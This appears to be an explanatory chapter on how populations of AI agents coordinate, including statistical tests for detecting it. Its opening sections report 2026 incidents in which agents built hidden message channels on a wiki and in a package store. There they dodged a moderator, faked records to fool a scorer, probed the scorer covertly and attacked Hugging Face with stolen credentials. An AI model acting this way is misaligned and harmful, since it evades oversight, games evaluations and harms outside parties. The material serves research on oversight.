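In the clinic and group-order experiments, people gave the agents a way to send messages. Twice in 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart made their own channels. One group wrote on a disused public wiki, and the other in a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. Both groups left traces for others to find, as ants do when they coordinate.

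### Traces that guide others

Stigmergy is coordination through traces in a shared environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 for termites, which respond to the half-built nest rather than to orders. Ant trails are the most familiar example. An ant that has found food marks the ground with scent on its way home. Other ants tend to follow the scent, and those that reach the food add more, so the trail grows stronger with use.

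Biologists have studied this by letting Argentine ants choose between two equally long bridges. In the usual model, if A ants have crossed the first bridge and B ants the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

$$P=\frac{(20+A)^2}{(20+A)^2+(20+B)^2}$$

After 30 crossings of one bridge and 20 of the other, the next ant takes the busier bridge 61 percent of the time. After 90 and 30 crossings, it does so 83 percent of the time, although only 75 percent of the earlier ants did. A small early lead therefore tends to grow until nearly all the ants use one bridge. This is the same positive feedback as in majority-following, but the record of earlier choices is on the ground, so no ant needs a list of them.

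Traces can also link agents that are never active at the same time. An ant can follow a trail long after the ant that laid it has gone. The scent evaporates, which lets a colony abandon a trail to food that has run out, but a computer file stays until someone deletes it.

Machines can use any space that some agents can write to and others can read in the way ants use the ground. It might be a folder, a log or a web page, even one that nobody intended for messages. In a technical report on the second incident, OpenAI describes how this began during training. Agents wrote notes into shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and started using the same place to collaborate. The first notes were stigmergy in the ants' sense, since the writer had no reader in mind. Later messages had named recipients,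 unlike ant trails, but they depended on the same shared space.

### The disused wiki

After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the open web for AI agents. Most of these researchers worked for a group called the Nightingale Collective. The four published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September 2026. Its main finding, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, concerned agents with a task that required looking things up online. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to write to an obscure German wiki using only their read access.

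The site, DseWiki, was a 25-year-old programming resource that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Its old software accepted edits through the type of web request that normally only fetches a page.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline. Agents posted test links on a wiki's practice page on 11 May and began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had stopped the agents, but there was a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

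The agents made roughly 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they had given themselves. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, cautions that this is a count of names. One agent could have used several, so the number of agents is unknown. The agents' link to OpenAI is better established. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses, and Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names referring to the company. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

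The agents had a time limit and used the wiki mainly to help one another finish. They asked for answers, pooled the ones they had, and shared ways around their internet restrictions. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* adds that they left instructions for agents that had not yet arrived. An agent could therefore benefit from the work of another whose run had already ended.

By 19 June the agents had noticed that a moderator, who had not written to them, was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last, and one agent posted a notice about where to look if a page disappeared.

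Nobody has established how so many agents came to use this particular wiki. They may have found it independently, because copies of one model that look for the same kind of site are likely to search in the same way. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, to name well-known forums and wikis that accept edits through ordinary page requests. The second wiki it suggested was UseModWiki, the type of software that DseWiki appears to run on. A model can therefore think of such sites without contact with other agents, although this only narrows the search to a type of software, not to one website.

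Willison suggests that training then taught agents to use the wiki. If agents that used it earned higher scores, training would have reinforced whatever led them there, and later copies might have started out knowing where to go. This would require the tasks to have been part of training, which the researchers could not determine. A third possibility, which could have worked alongside the others, is feedback through the traces agents left behind. Once DseWiki held useful answers, any agent that came across it had a reason to stay and add more.

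DseWiki was probably not the only such site. By 10 September, volunteers had reported similar traces on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small and unconfirmed.

### A message board made of folder names

The second incident began in a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each ran in its own closed environment, but all fetched software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory, which did not hide one user's activity from another.

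Agents had left notes in the store before. On 12 May an agent in a training run was missing a file and wrote a note asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July when it replaced the store, which had crashed under heavy use by agents. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again.

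*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records.

One agent discovered that it could create folders in the store. After concluding that its task was impossible, it realised that other agents could read the folders' names. On the evening of 8 July it created a folder called "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". PHASEONE was part of the name of the program it had to attack, and the number identified the weakness. "No consumer" meant that nothing in the program used the output that the weakness affected. The agent later took the name PHASEONE10841.

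Three hours after this first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent were copies of a research model OpenAI had never intended to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,200 were a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched.

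Other agents had used a different feature of the store to start a board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 started its own. PHASEONE10841 did not know about the earlier board. The newer one soon received far more messages.

The counts of agents and messages are reliable. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of almost all the others. The agents' aims and how well they worked together are less certain. The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They warn that these copies made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models on the board, and the researchers could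 not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

### Formats, mailboxes and rules

The agents quickly settled on a format. Messages began with "zz" because the tool they used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages appeared first. The type of message came next, such as ASK, ANSWER or OFFER, usually followed by the names of the sender and the recipient. Many messages ended with a label for the reader to put on its reply. To send a file, an agent cut it into pieces and stored them in the names of hundreds or thousands of folders.

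The mailbox shows how one of these conventions spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder as its mailbox and announced it to the others, but no agent ever put anything in it. About five hours later, another agent, which was having trouble with the enormous list of messages, created an inbox, apparently independently, and asked its peers to leave replies there. The first message from a peer arrived about five hours after that. Later that day, a third agent made an inbox, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected it and copied the pattern. That last inbox eventually held 124 entries.

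A mailbox is a convention in the strict sense, because it is useless until other agents post to it. The first mailbox failed, although it was much like the ones that later succeeded. These agents had to invent the options as well as choose among them, whereas in the naming-game experiments with language models, the experimenters supplied the possible names.

The agents also made rules for shared resources. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal, and some files had an owner, the only agent allowed to change them. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

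Nothing enforced these rules, and they sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no reply and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD.

Another weakness was that any agent could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. To do this, an agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. This proves that the message came from whoever published the key, but not that this agent had a right to the name.

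At least 19 agents published keys that day. Some checked the signatures they received, but one acted on a signed message without checking it.

The table shows how widely the agents used these conventions up to 13 July. The categories overlap.

| Type of entry on the board | Number |
|---|---|
| Readable messages of all kinds | 63,363 |
| Messages to a particular agent | 24,778 |
| Entries using a mailbox | 19,504 |
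| Messages coordinating work | 3,810 |
| Signed messages | 429 |

### A coordinator that appointed itself

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining compute budget. It introduced itself and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over its research and posted a file of its findings.

Nobody had given the newcomer authority over other agents, but it began assigning them work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents.

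Its influence was limited, since other agents made about 90 percent of assignments and were the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face. Simon describes a temporary hierarchy and finds no evidence of stable ranks or enforceable commands. OpenAI had assigned no leader, so the roles emerged from the agents' own exchanges, which shows that a population that organises itself can still have leaders.

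### Agents that risked their own tasks

The coordinator's main aim was to find a general way to pass impossible tasks. The agents spent much of their joint work making cheating look legitimate to the automated scorer, which included falsifying parts of their own records.

Some of this work required experiments that could end an agent's run. For example, agents could not observe how the scorer worked, because each agent's run stopped when it submitted its answer. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board once scoring began. An agent that did this would gain nothing, and a fault in the program could make the agent fail its task. Several agents tried, and one sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that had proposed the idea set up a more ambitious version, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the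 risk to its own task was too high.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. The recruiters sometimes applied pressure. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent appears to have gone ahead.

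Another agent volunteered to try restarting its own environment, announced the attempt and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, its peers posted increasingly worried messages and finally warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Wijk and colleagues quote agents that described such acts as altruistic. But the volunteers may have given up less than it seems, because many had concluded that they were already disqualified. They may also have treated requests from their peers as instructions. Simon points out that a model's written reasons do not establish its motive.

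### A false belief that spread

The agents did not need any of this to get a passing score. Within an hour of the board's creation, one agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags, and another later confirmed the suggestion by comparing a predicted flag with a real one. Any agent could then have worked out its own flag and submitted it.

The agents held back because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their records and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness. The largest projects on the board, and most of the motivation for attacking Hugging Face, therefore concerned a check that OpenAI was not using.

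The agents treated this belief as settled. According to Wijk and colleagues, some warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, because a record of seeing one would supposedly disqualify them. Newcomers that followed this advice also learned the false belief.

Simon explains why so much agreement proved so little. The confirmations that agents gave one another mostly went back to the same document, so they added no new evidence. Suppose that a reader of the paper has an 80 percent chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question about the scorer, and that neither answer is more likely beforehand. If two readers independently reach the same answer, the chance that it is correct rises to

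$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\approx 94\%$$

If the second reader only repeats the first, the chance stays at 80 percent, however many others repeat it. Copies of one model that read the same paper are closer to this case, because they are likely to misread it in the same way. Signatures do not help, since they confirm who sent a claim, not whether it is true.

The agents corrected mistakes when they could observe the result. Their environments sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. That theory lost support when agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. Another agent used a theory to predict when the next wave of restarts would come, and its peers rejected the theory when the prediction failed. The agents could not test their belief about the scorer in this way, because none of them could watch it reach a verdict.

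### Joining, refusing and stopping

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

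Most agents apparently joined without being told to. Wijk and colleagues had their AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 joined partly to help other agents. Only 25 had received an assignment or were following a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly correct, a report of success on the board drew more agents than any coordinator did.

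The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One judged a peer's activity malicious and stayed away from it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

The board's rules could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the request because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Such cases were rare. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that they had no way to do so, although they had not looked for one.

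At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main organisers of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the board terminated them, but do not know what. Activity then declined, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, when it also disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. Stopping the original agents had not been enough, because their files remained and other agents had already used them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found code and key material in the store and used them to regain administrator access. A later group also rediscovered the message board and adopted its signatures.

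### Why the agents organised

The best-supported explanation for why agents sought help is that some of their tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more computation for reasoning, which gave them longer to search for alternatives. But impossible tasks do not explain why an agent would keep helping others when this could not improve its own score.

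The agents' similarity helps explain how they organised so quickly. Two of them invented the mailbox separately, and two groups started message boards within hours of each other. This resembles the matching branch names in Anthropic's experiment. Copies of one model are also likely to interpret a terse folder name the same way. However, the agents in July also had the same tools and obstacles, so different models might have arrived at some of the same solutions. The records also contain clear cases of copying.

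OpenAI attributes this behaviour to training. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it gave the research model extra training in persistence and teamwork. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating carried over when the tool was switched off. In some of these cases, agents improvised a channel and training rewarded the result. The research model had also trained while the earlier message board existed. When OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

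This would explain the helpfulness that impossible tasks do not explain, but it is an inference from training records. OpenAI did not report training a similar model without the collaboration tool, a comparison that would show whether the habit depends on the tool.

The agents may also have imitated people. Language models learn from forums, wikis and discussions among programmers, where people label questions, reply by name and warn newcomers. Simon is almost certain that the agents' individual habits came from such material. He is less sure that they inherited a whole pattern of behaviour, because the task, the tools and training could have led them to combine familiar habits in a new way.

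Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, spent years studying how people communicate in disasters. When their usual channels fail, people gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups and invent conventions. During the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, a single hashtag replaced competing ones on Twitter after emergency responders coordinated. Simon recognised the same behaviour in the agents, which also gathered on an available channel, divided up work and took risks for strangers.

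The comparison helps describe what the agents did but does less to explain it. People in a disaster have lost a channel they were allowed to use, whereas OpenAI had deliberately given these agents none. Simon found no sign that the agents' conventions expressed solidarity, as a hashtag can. The wiki and the message board also do not independently confirm a general pattern, since both involved agents from one company.

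Simon suggests that agents organise, rather than merely talk, when they share a pressing task. He contrasts the two incidents with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one large study found that most agents never returned to their own discussions. Other studies of Moltbook found signs of governance and organised movements, so the contrast is not clear-cut. A shared task is also not enough by itself. In Silo-Bench, a set of laboratory tasks that agents can solve only by combining what each knows, the agents exchanged many messages but often failed to put the information together. Groups of 50 or more solved none of the hardest tasks.

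No small experiment has yet reproduced the whole sequence from a first note to an organised population. OpenAI created a follow-up test that measures how often agents break into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. The test measured only break-ins, so it does not show whether these agents would still build a message board.

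## How to tell whether a population is coordinating

The agents on OpenAI's network in July 2026 left tens of thousands of messages, so their influence on one another was easy to establish. Usually an observer has only a record of what each agent did. Agents can look coordinated in such a record when they are not, because copies of one model with the same prompt tend to act alike even if they never interact.

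Fluctuations in agreement tell us more about whether agents are coordinating than the average level of agreement. If 50 agents each choose A 90 percent of the time, whatever the others do, the number choosing A varies around 45 with a standard deviation of about 2. If the agents influence one another, several tend to leave A together, so the number varies more. But a shared signal that changes from round to round, such as a news report, would produce the same swings.

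### Separating influence from common cause

The most direct test is to cut the coupling between the agents and change nothing else. Huygens did this by moving one clock away, and Ezaki and colleagues did it by setting the coupling to zero. If the agents stay aligned after the cut, they did not need to influence one another. To make the cut, the observer must know every channel between the agents. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but they could still reach one another through a store of software packages.

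An observer can also compare how agents behave alone and in a group. When Flint and colleagues did this, some groups settled on a word that their members had disfavoured when alone, which a shared preference cannot explain. But an agent run alone lacks the history it would have in a group. For a fairer comparison, the observer can give it messages recorded in earlier runs, which it can react to without affecting the agents that wrote them.

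An observer can run a shuffling test with only the record of the agents' choices. Suppose two agents choose the same option in 80 of 100 rounds. The observer shifts one agent's record by ten rounds and counts the matches again. If the two still match about 80 times, a stable preference is enough to explain the agreement. If the matches fall to about 50, something links the choices round by round, though it could be a changing signal that both agents receive. Pairing the agents with new partners is a different test, which shows whether they have adapted to specific partners. The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues lost most of their extra profit when they met new partners, which shows that they had adapted to their original ones.

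Disturbing one agent gives the strongest evidence of influence. In each round, a coin toss decides whether that agent does A or B, and the observer records what a second agent does next. The coin is independent of any signal the agents share, so a shared signal cannot explain a consistent response. Suppose the second agent chooses A 70 percent of the time after the first does A, and 50 percent after it does B. With 50 rounds of each, the difference is about twice its standard error, so a hundred rounds are just enough to detect it. An effect half as large would take about four times as many. A negative result applies only to the disturbed agent, and other agents may have more influence.

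### Information that only the group carries

These tests can show that agents influence one another, but not whether their actions complement each other. To determine that, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) recommends dividing up the information that agents' actions carry about an outcome.

Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Either coin alone is useless for predicting the outcome, but the two together determine it. They carry one bit of synergistic information, or synergy, which is available only from both sources at once. If the second agent copies the first and the outcome is simply the first coin, both agents carry the same bit, which is redundant. If the second agent instead tosses its own coin, the first agent's bit is unique to it. The total is

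$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Redundant}+\text{Unique}_1+\text{Unique}_2+\text{Synergistic}$$

where $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing the actions $X_1$ and $X_2$ reduces uncertainty about the outcome $Y$. An observer can measure the information in each agent's actions and in both together, which gives three equations for four unknowns. A common way to settle the fourth is to set the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts. Other rules exist, and some of the reasons for preferring one conflict with the reasons for preferring another. The number of terms also grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more agents, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets.

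Riedl and Rosas point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can supply only redundant information. A thousand agents that had all followed the majority in choosing the letter k would therefore show no synergy. A high synergy score suggests that agents play complementary roles, but a low score does not show that they are independent.

### A guessing game without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents. Each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents did not know the group's size or each other's guesses.

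Agents that all reason alike usually fail at this. If the target is 83 and all ten agents guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all then switch to 9, the total is 90, which is too high. The group needs, for example, three agents to guess 9 and seven to guess 8, but the agents have no way to arrange who guesses which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. One agent in this condition chose 8 to cover the lower part of the range in case others picked 9 or 10.

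One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round t and $X_{k,t}$ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. A positive value means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the sum of what each guess predicts separately. The measure counts redundant information once for every agent that carries it, so it can be negative even when synergy exists.

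Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled records. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses among agents within a round, which kept the total but broke any lasting roles. Another shifted agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

The pooled results showed synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence from single groups was weak. On the measure above, about 3.5 percent of groups passed at the 5 percent significance level, fewer than expected by chance. About 32 percent passed on a separate measure based on pairs of agents. That rate was lowest, at 18 percent, in the groups told to think about others.

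Those groups were also the only ones in which the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error. The best pair predicted it about as well as all three, so this stability came mainly from agents aligning with the shared feedback. Agents in these groups more often differed in lasting ways, such as consistently guessing high or low.

In his strictest test, Riedl removed whatever a group of agents searching independently would have produced. Only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy. But when he applied a simpler correction for trends over time to the same data, those groups no longer showed synergy and the groups in the other two conditions did. Riedl attributes the reversal to too little data per group. That prompt may well have created complementary roles, but a result that depends this much on the correction needs confirmation on other tasks.

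The three conditions solved the task about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. The small model Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14 percent of games in any condition, compared with 60 to 75 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in repetitive reasoning as it tried to reconcile its own search with what others might be doing. Riedl reduced the problem by telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

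### Warning signs near a critical point

An observer may also want to know whether a disordered population is about to align. For agents that follow the majority with force b and have no preference of their own, the difference m between the two camps changes on average at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\tanh(bm)-m\approx-(1-b)\,m$$

If b is below 1, a majority shrinks to about 37 percent of its size in $1/(1-b)$ units of time, where one unit gives each agent one turn on average. This approximation holds for small majorities. As b approaches the critical value of 1, the majority takes longer and longer to shrink, which physicists call critical slowing down.

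Chance majorities also grow larger, because new ones form before earlier ones have faded. For N agents, the standard deviation of m is about $1/\sqrt{N(1-b)}$. This slow fading also makes successive observations more alike.

| Majority force b | Recovery time | Standard deviation of m with 1,000 agents | Correlation between observations one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
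| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

An observer could measure the quantities in the last two columns without disturbing the population or knowing b. A noisier environment alone could increase fluctuations, so an increase is stronger evidence if recovery has also slowed.

These signs appear only if the population approaches its critical point gradually. A software update could raise b from 0.5 to 1.5 overnight without the population ever passing through 0.9. Itkin's extra line with the vote totals strengthened GPT-4o's majority force in this way. Abrupt transitions can also come with little warning. A population may recover quickly from every small disturbance until a large one tips it into another state. Floyd and Jacobson's simulated routers looked disordered until a chance cluster grew large enough to absorb the rest.

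Short records are also a problem, because slow recovery leaves fewer independent observations when the observer needs them. At b = 0.9, a record of 50 time units covers only five recovery times, so a variance estimate would typically be off by about 60 percent.

### A large population that coordinated little

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that a large population may coordinate very little. *Molt Dynamics* (Yee and Sharma, 2026) reports more than 770,000 agents on the network, but only 90,704 were active during the three weeks studied. A later version of the study, *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026), places 93.5 percent of the active agents in a group that took little part.

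Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical discussions for collaboration and found 164 in which at least three agents had exchanged five or more comments over at least half an hour. Eleven of these, or 6.7 percent, met their standard for success, and the collaborations scored clearly worse than similar threads with a single agent. Yee and Koh warn that the longer, busier discussions may have concerned harder problems. Their score also counts code and tests toward success, though a thread can contain both without solving the problem.

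The study also identified 10,323 cascades, in which a phrase of two to five words appeared in posts by at least two agents. Copies of one model often choose the same words, so many of these phrases may not have spread between agents. The evidence on repeated exposure is also hard to interpret. In one analysis, seeing a phrase more often made an agent more likely to adopt it, though the effect diminished with repetition, but in another, each extra exposure was associated with a 47 percent lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh classified only six cascades as spreading a behavior.

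*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined whether Moltbook's agents develop a society. According to The Decoder, it covered about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments, and found that the agents did not learn from one another or form anything resembling social structures. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) studied eight months of activity and found many of the statistical regularities of human communities. The two findings are compatible, because a population can resemble a human community in its overall statistics without its members adapting to each other.

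Some agents did respond to what others wrote. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a study in which posts that others could act on drew more replies warning against unsafe behaviour. But developers train many models to give such warnings, so an agent might write the same reply without having learned any norm on the site.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined viral stories of agents that founded religions or declared hostility to humanity, and concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven this behavior. Li based this on when the agents posted. The software that runs most of them activates them at regular intervals, and a person who prompts an agent interrupts that schedule. Irregular posting is therefore stronger evidence of human involvement than regular posting is of independence, because an owner could give an agent its instructions once and let it follow them on schedule.

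*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites separate evidence that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. Their working hours could then be a common cause that makes thousands of agents active at the same time, even if none had detected the others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats Moltbook as having no people in the loop, so its results may partly reflect the behavior of the agents' owners. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence for spontaneous coordination, and we can infer little from its failures about what agents with a shared task could do.

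### Simulated populations

Simulations avoid hidden human prompting, but they simplify the agents. For *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. Following an instruction to be either collective or selfish, each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. The code played the games, so no language model made decisions during play.

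In one game, each player either keeps a unit of money or contributes it to a fund that is doubled and shared equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four but only about 3 percent in a group of 64, so the temptation to keep the money is much greater in the larger group.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users whose agents had earned more. The table shows the population's final state. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the worst possible group total to 100 percent for the best.

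| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups probably did better partly because some were made up entirely of collective agents, which did well and attracted imitators. If half of all agents are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but almost no group of 64 will be. The players were anonymous and could not communicate, and the users cared only about earnings. The results show where imitation could lead under those conditions, not what hundreds of live agents would do.

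Using code made it unusually easy to measure how the agents influenced one another. Willis and colleagues recorded how each strategy responded to all 5,461 possible histories in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. In the shared-fund game, Gemini's collective strategies typically contributed only if all three other players had just done so, whereas those from Claude and GPT typically contributed only if at least one had. An observer can rarely test live agents this thoroughly.

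*Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents* (Zomer and De Domenico, 2026) compares interacting language models with simple particles, which follow fixed formulas, in a search for the best value of a mathematical function. Individual language-model agents made better decisions than particles, but groups of them tended to agree too early on a poor solution. In *Issue #83* of his newsletter, De Domenico explains that the agents could imitate one another and get stuck. Changing who communicated with whom reduced the problem, but the search was then usually slower than the particles' search. Strong agreement in such a group can therefore be a sign that the agents have stopped looking for a better solution.

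Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested whether averaging predicts what networked agents will agree on. The agents exchanged text messages, and their disagreement usually shrank exponentially, as it does under averaging. But they did not settle on the opinion that averaging predicted, and their final opinion depended little on their starting opinions. Under averaging, raising every starting value by 10 would raise the final value by 10. This weak dependence suggests that the agents reach their final opinion because they share a preference for it, even while they influence one another.

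Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI built Emergence World, a platform that runs agents continuously for weeks and could reveal changes that short tests miss. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* (2026) describes an experiment with ten agents in five parallel worlds. In one world, the agents turned to crime, burned down a virtual police station and died out. According to Emergence AI's account in Verdict, Claude agents followed the rules when they had a world to themselves but committed theft and intimidation when they shared one with other models.

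Changing which models an agent is placed with is a reasonable test of influence, but this comparison has too few runs to separate the effect of mixing models from chance. Agents in one world share a history, and a single early theft could change how all of them behave, so ten agents are not ten independent observations. The reports are also hard to reconcile, since Shaastra describes the result as chaos every time. To find out whether other models led the Claude agents to steal, experimenters would need to run each mixture many times and replace the first theft with a harmless act in half the runs.

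## What human overseers can do about a population that organises itself

Once an observer finds that agents are influencing one another, someone must decide whether and how to intervene. The usual safeguard is to test and approve a model before running many copies of it, but De Marzo told Dolan that testing models one at a time reveals little about how a population of them will behave.

### Groups that settle on what their members disfavour

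De Marzo and colleagues found that agents can keep one another choosing an option that each of them is inclined to reject, an effect they call collective misalignment. In one test, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the group started evenly split, it always moved towards self-identification. When 90 percent of the agents started with biological sex, almost every run ended there. When 70 percent did, some runs ended with biological sex and others with self-identification.

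The outcome depends on the majority force b and the model's own preference h. A group can stay stuck on the disfavoured option if b is above 1 and h is small enough:

$$|h|<\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{b}}-\tfrac{1}{b}\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{b}}$$

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. When b is 2, the limit is about 0.27. In the earlier example, h is 0.2 and an agent with an evenly split list chooses A 69 percent of the time. If more than about 72 percent of the group starts with B, the group will probably settle with about 94 percent on B, even though an inspector who tested a single agent would have found a clear preference for A.

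More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. A temporary push can also have a lasting effect. When the experimenters added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones and later removed them, the ordinary agents kept the new opinion even though they had no memory. In a choice about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group only while they were present. De Marzo and colleagues report that stubborn agents equal to fewer than 10 percent of the group can sometimes be enough, but the 35 in the first example made up 41 percent of everyone present.

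"Misaligned" here means that a group has departed from its model's own preference, and some of the pairs were harmless, such as pizza and pasta. If a model's preference were bad, the same conformity could improve the outcome. The agents saw only a list of labels, with no arguments or consequences. The experiments therefore show that a safe preference in one agent does not guarantee the same preference in a group, but they do not show how often real groups would do harm.

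### Problems that no agent owns

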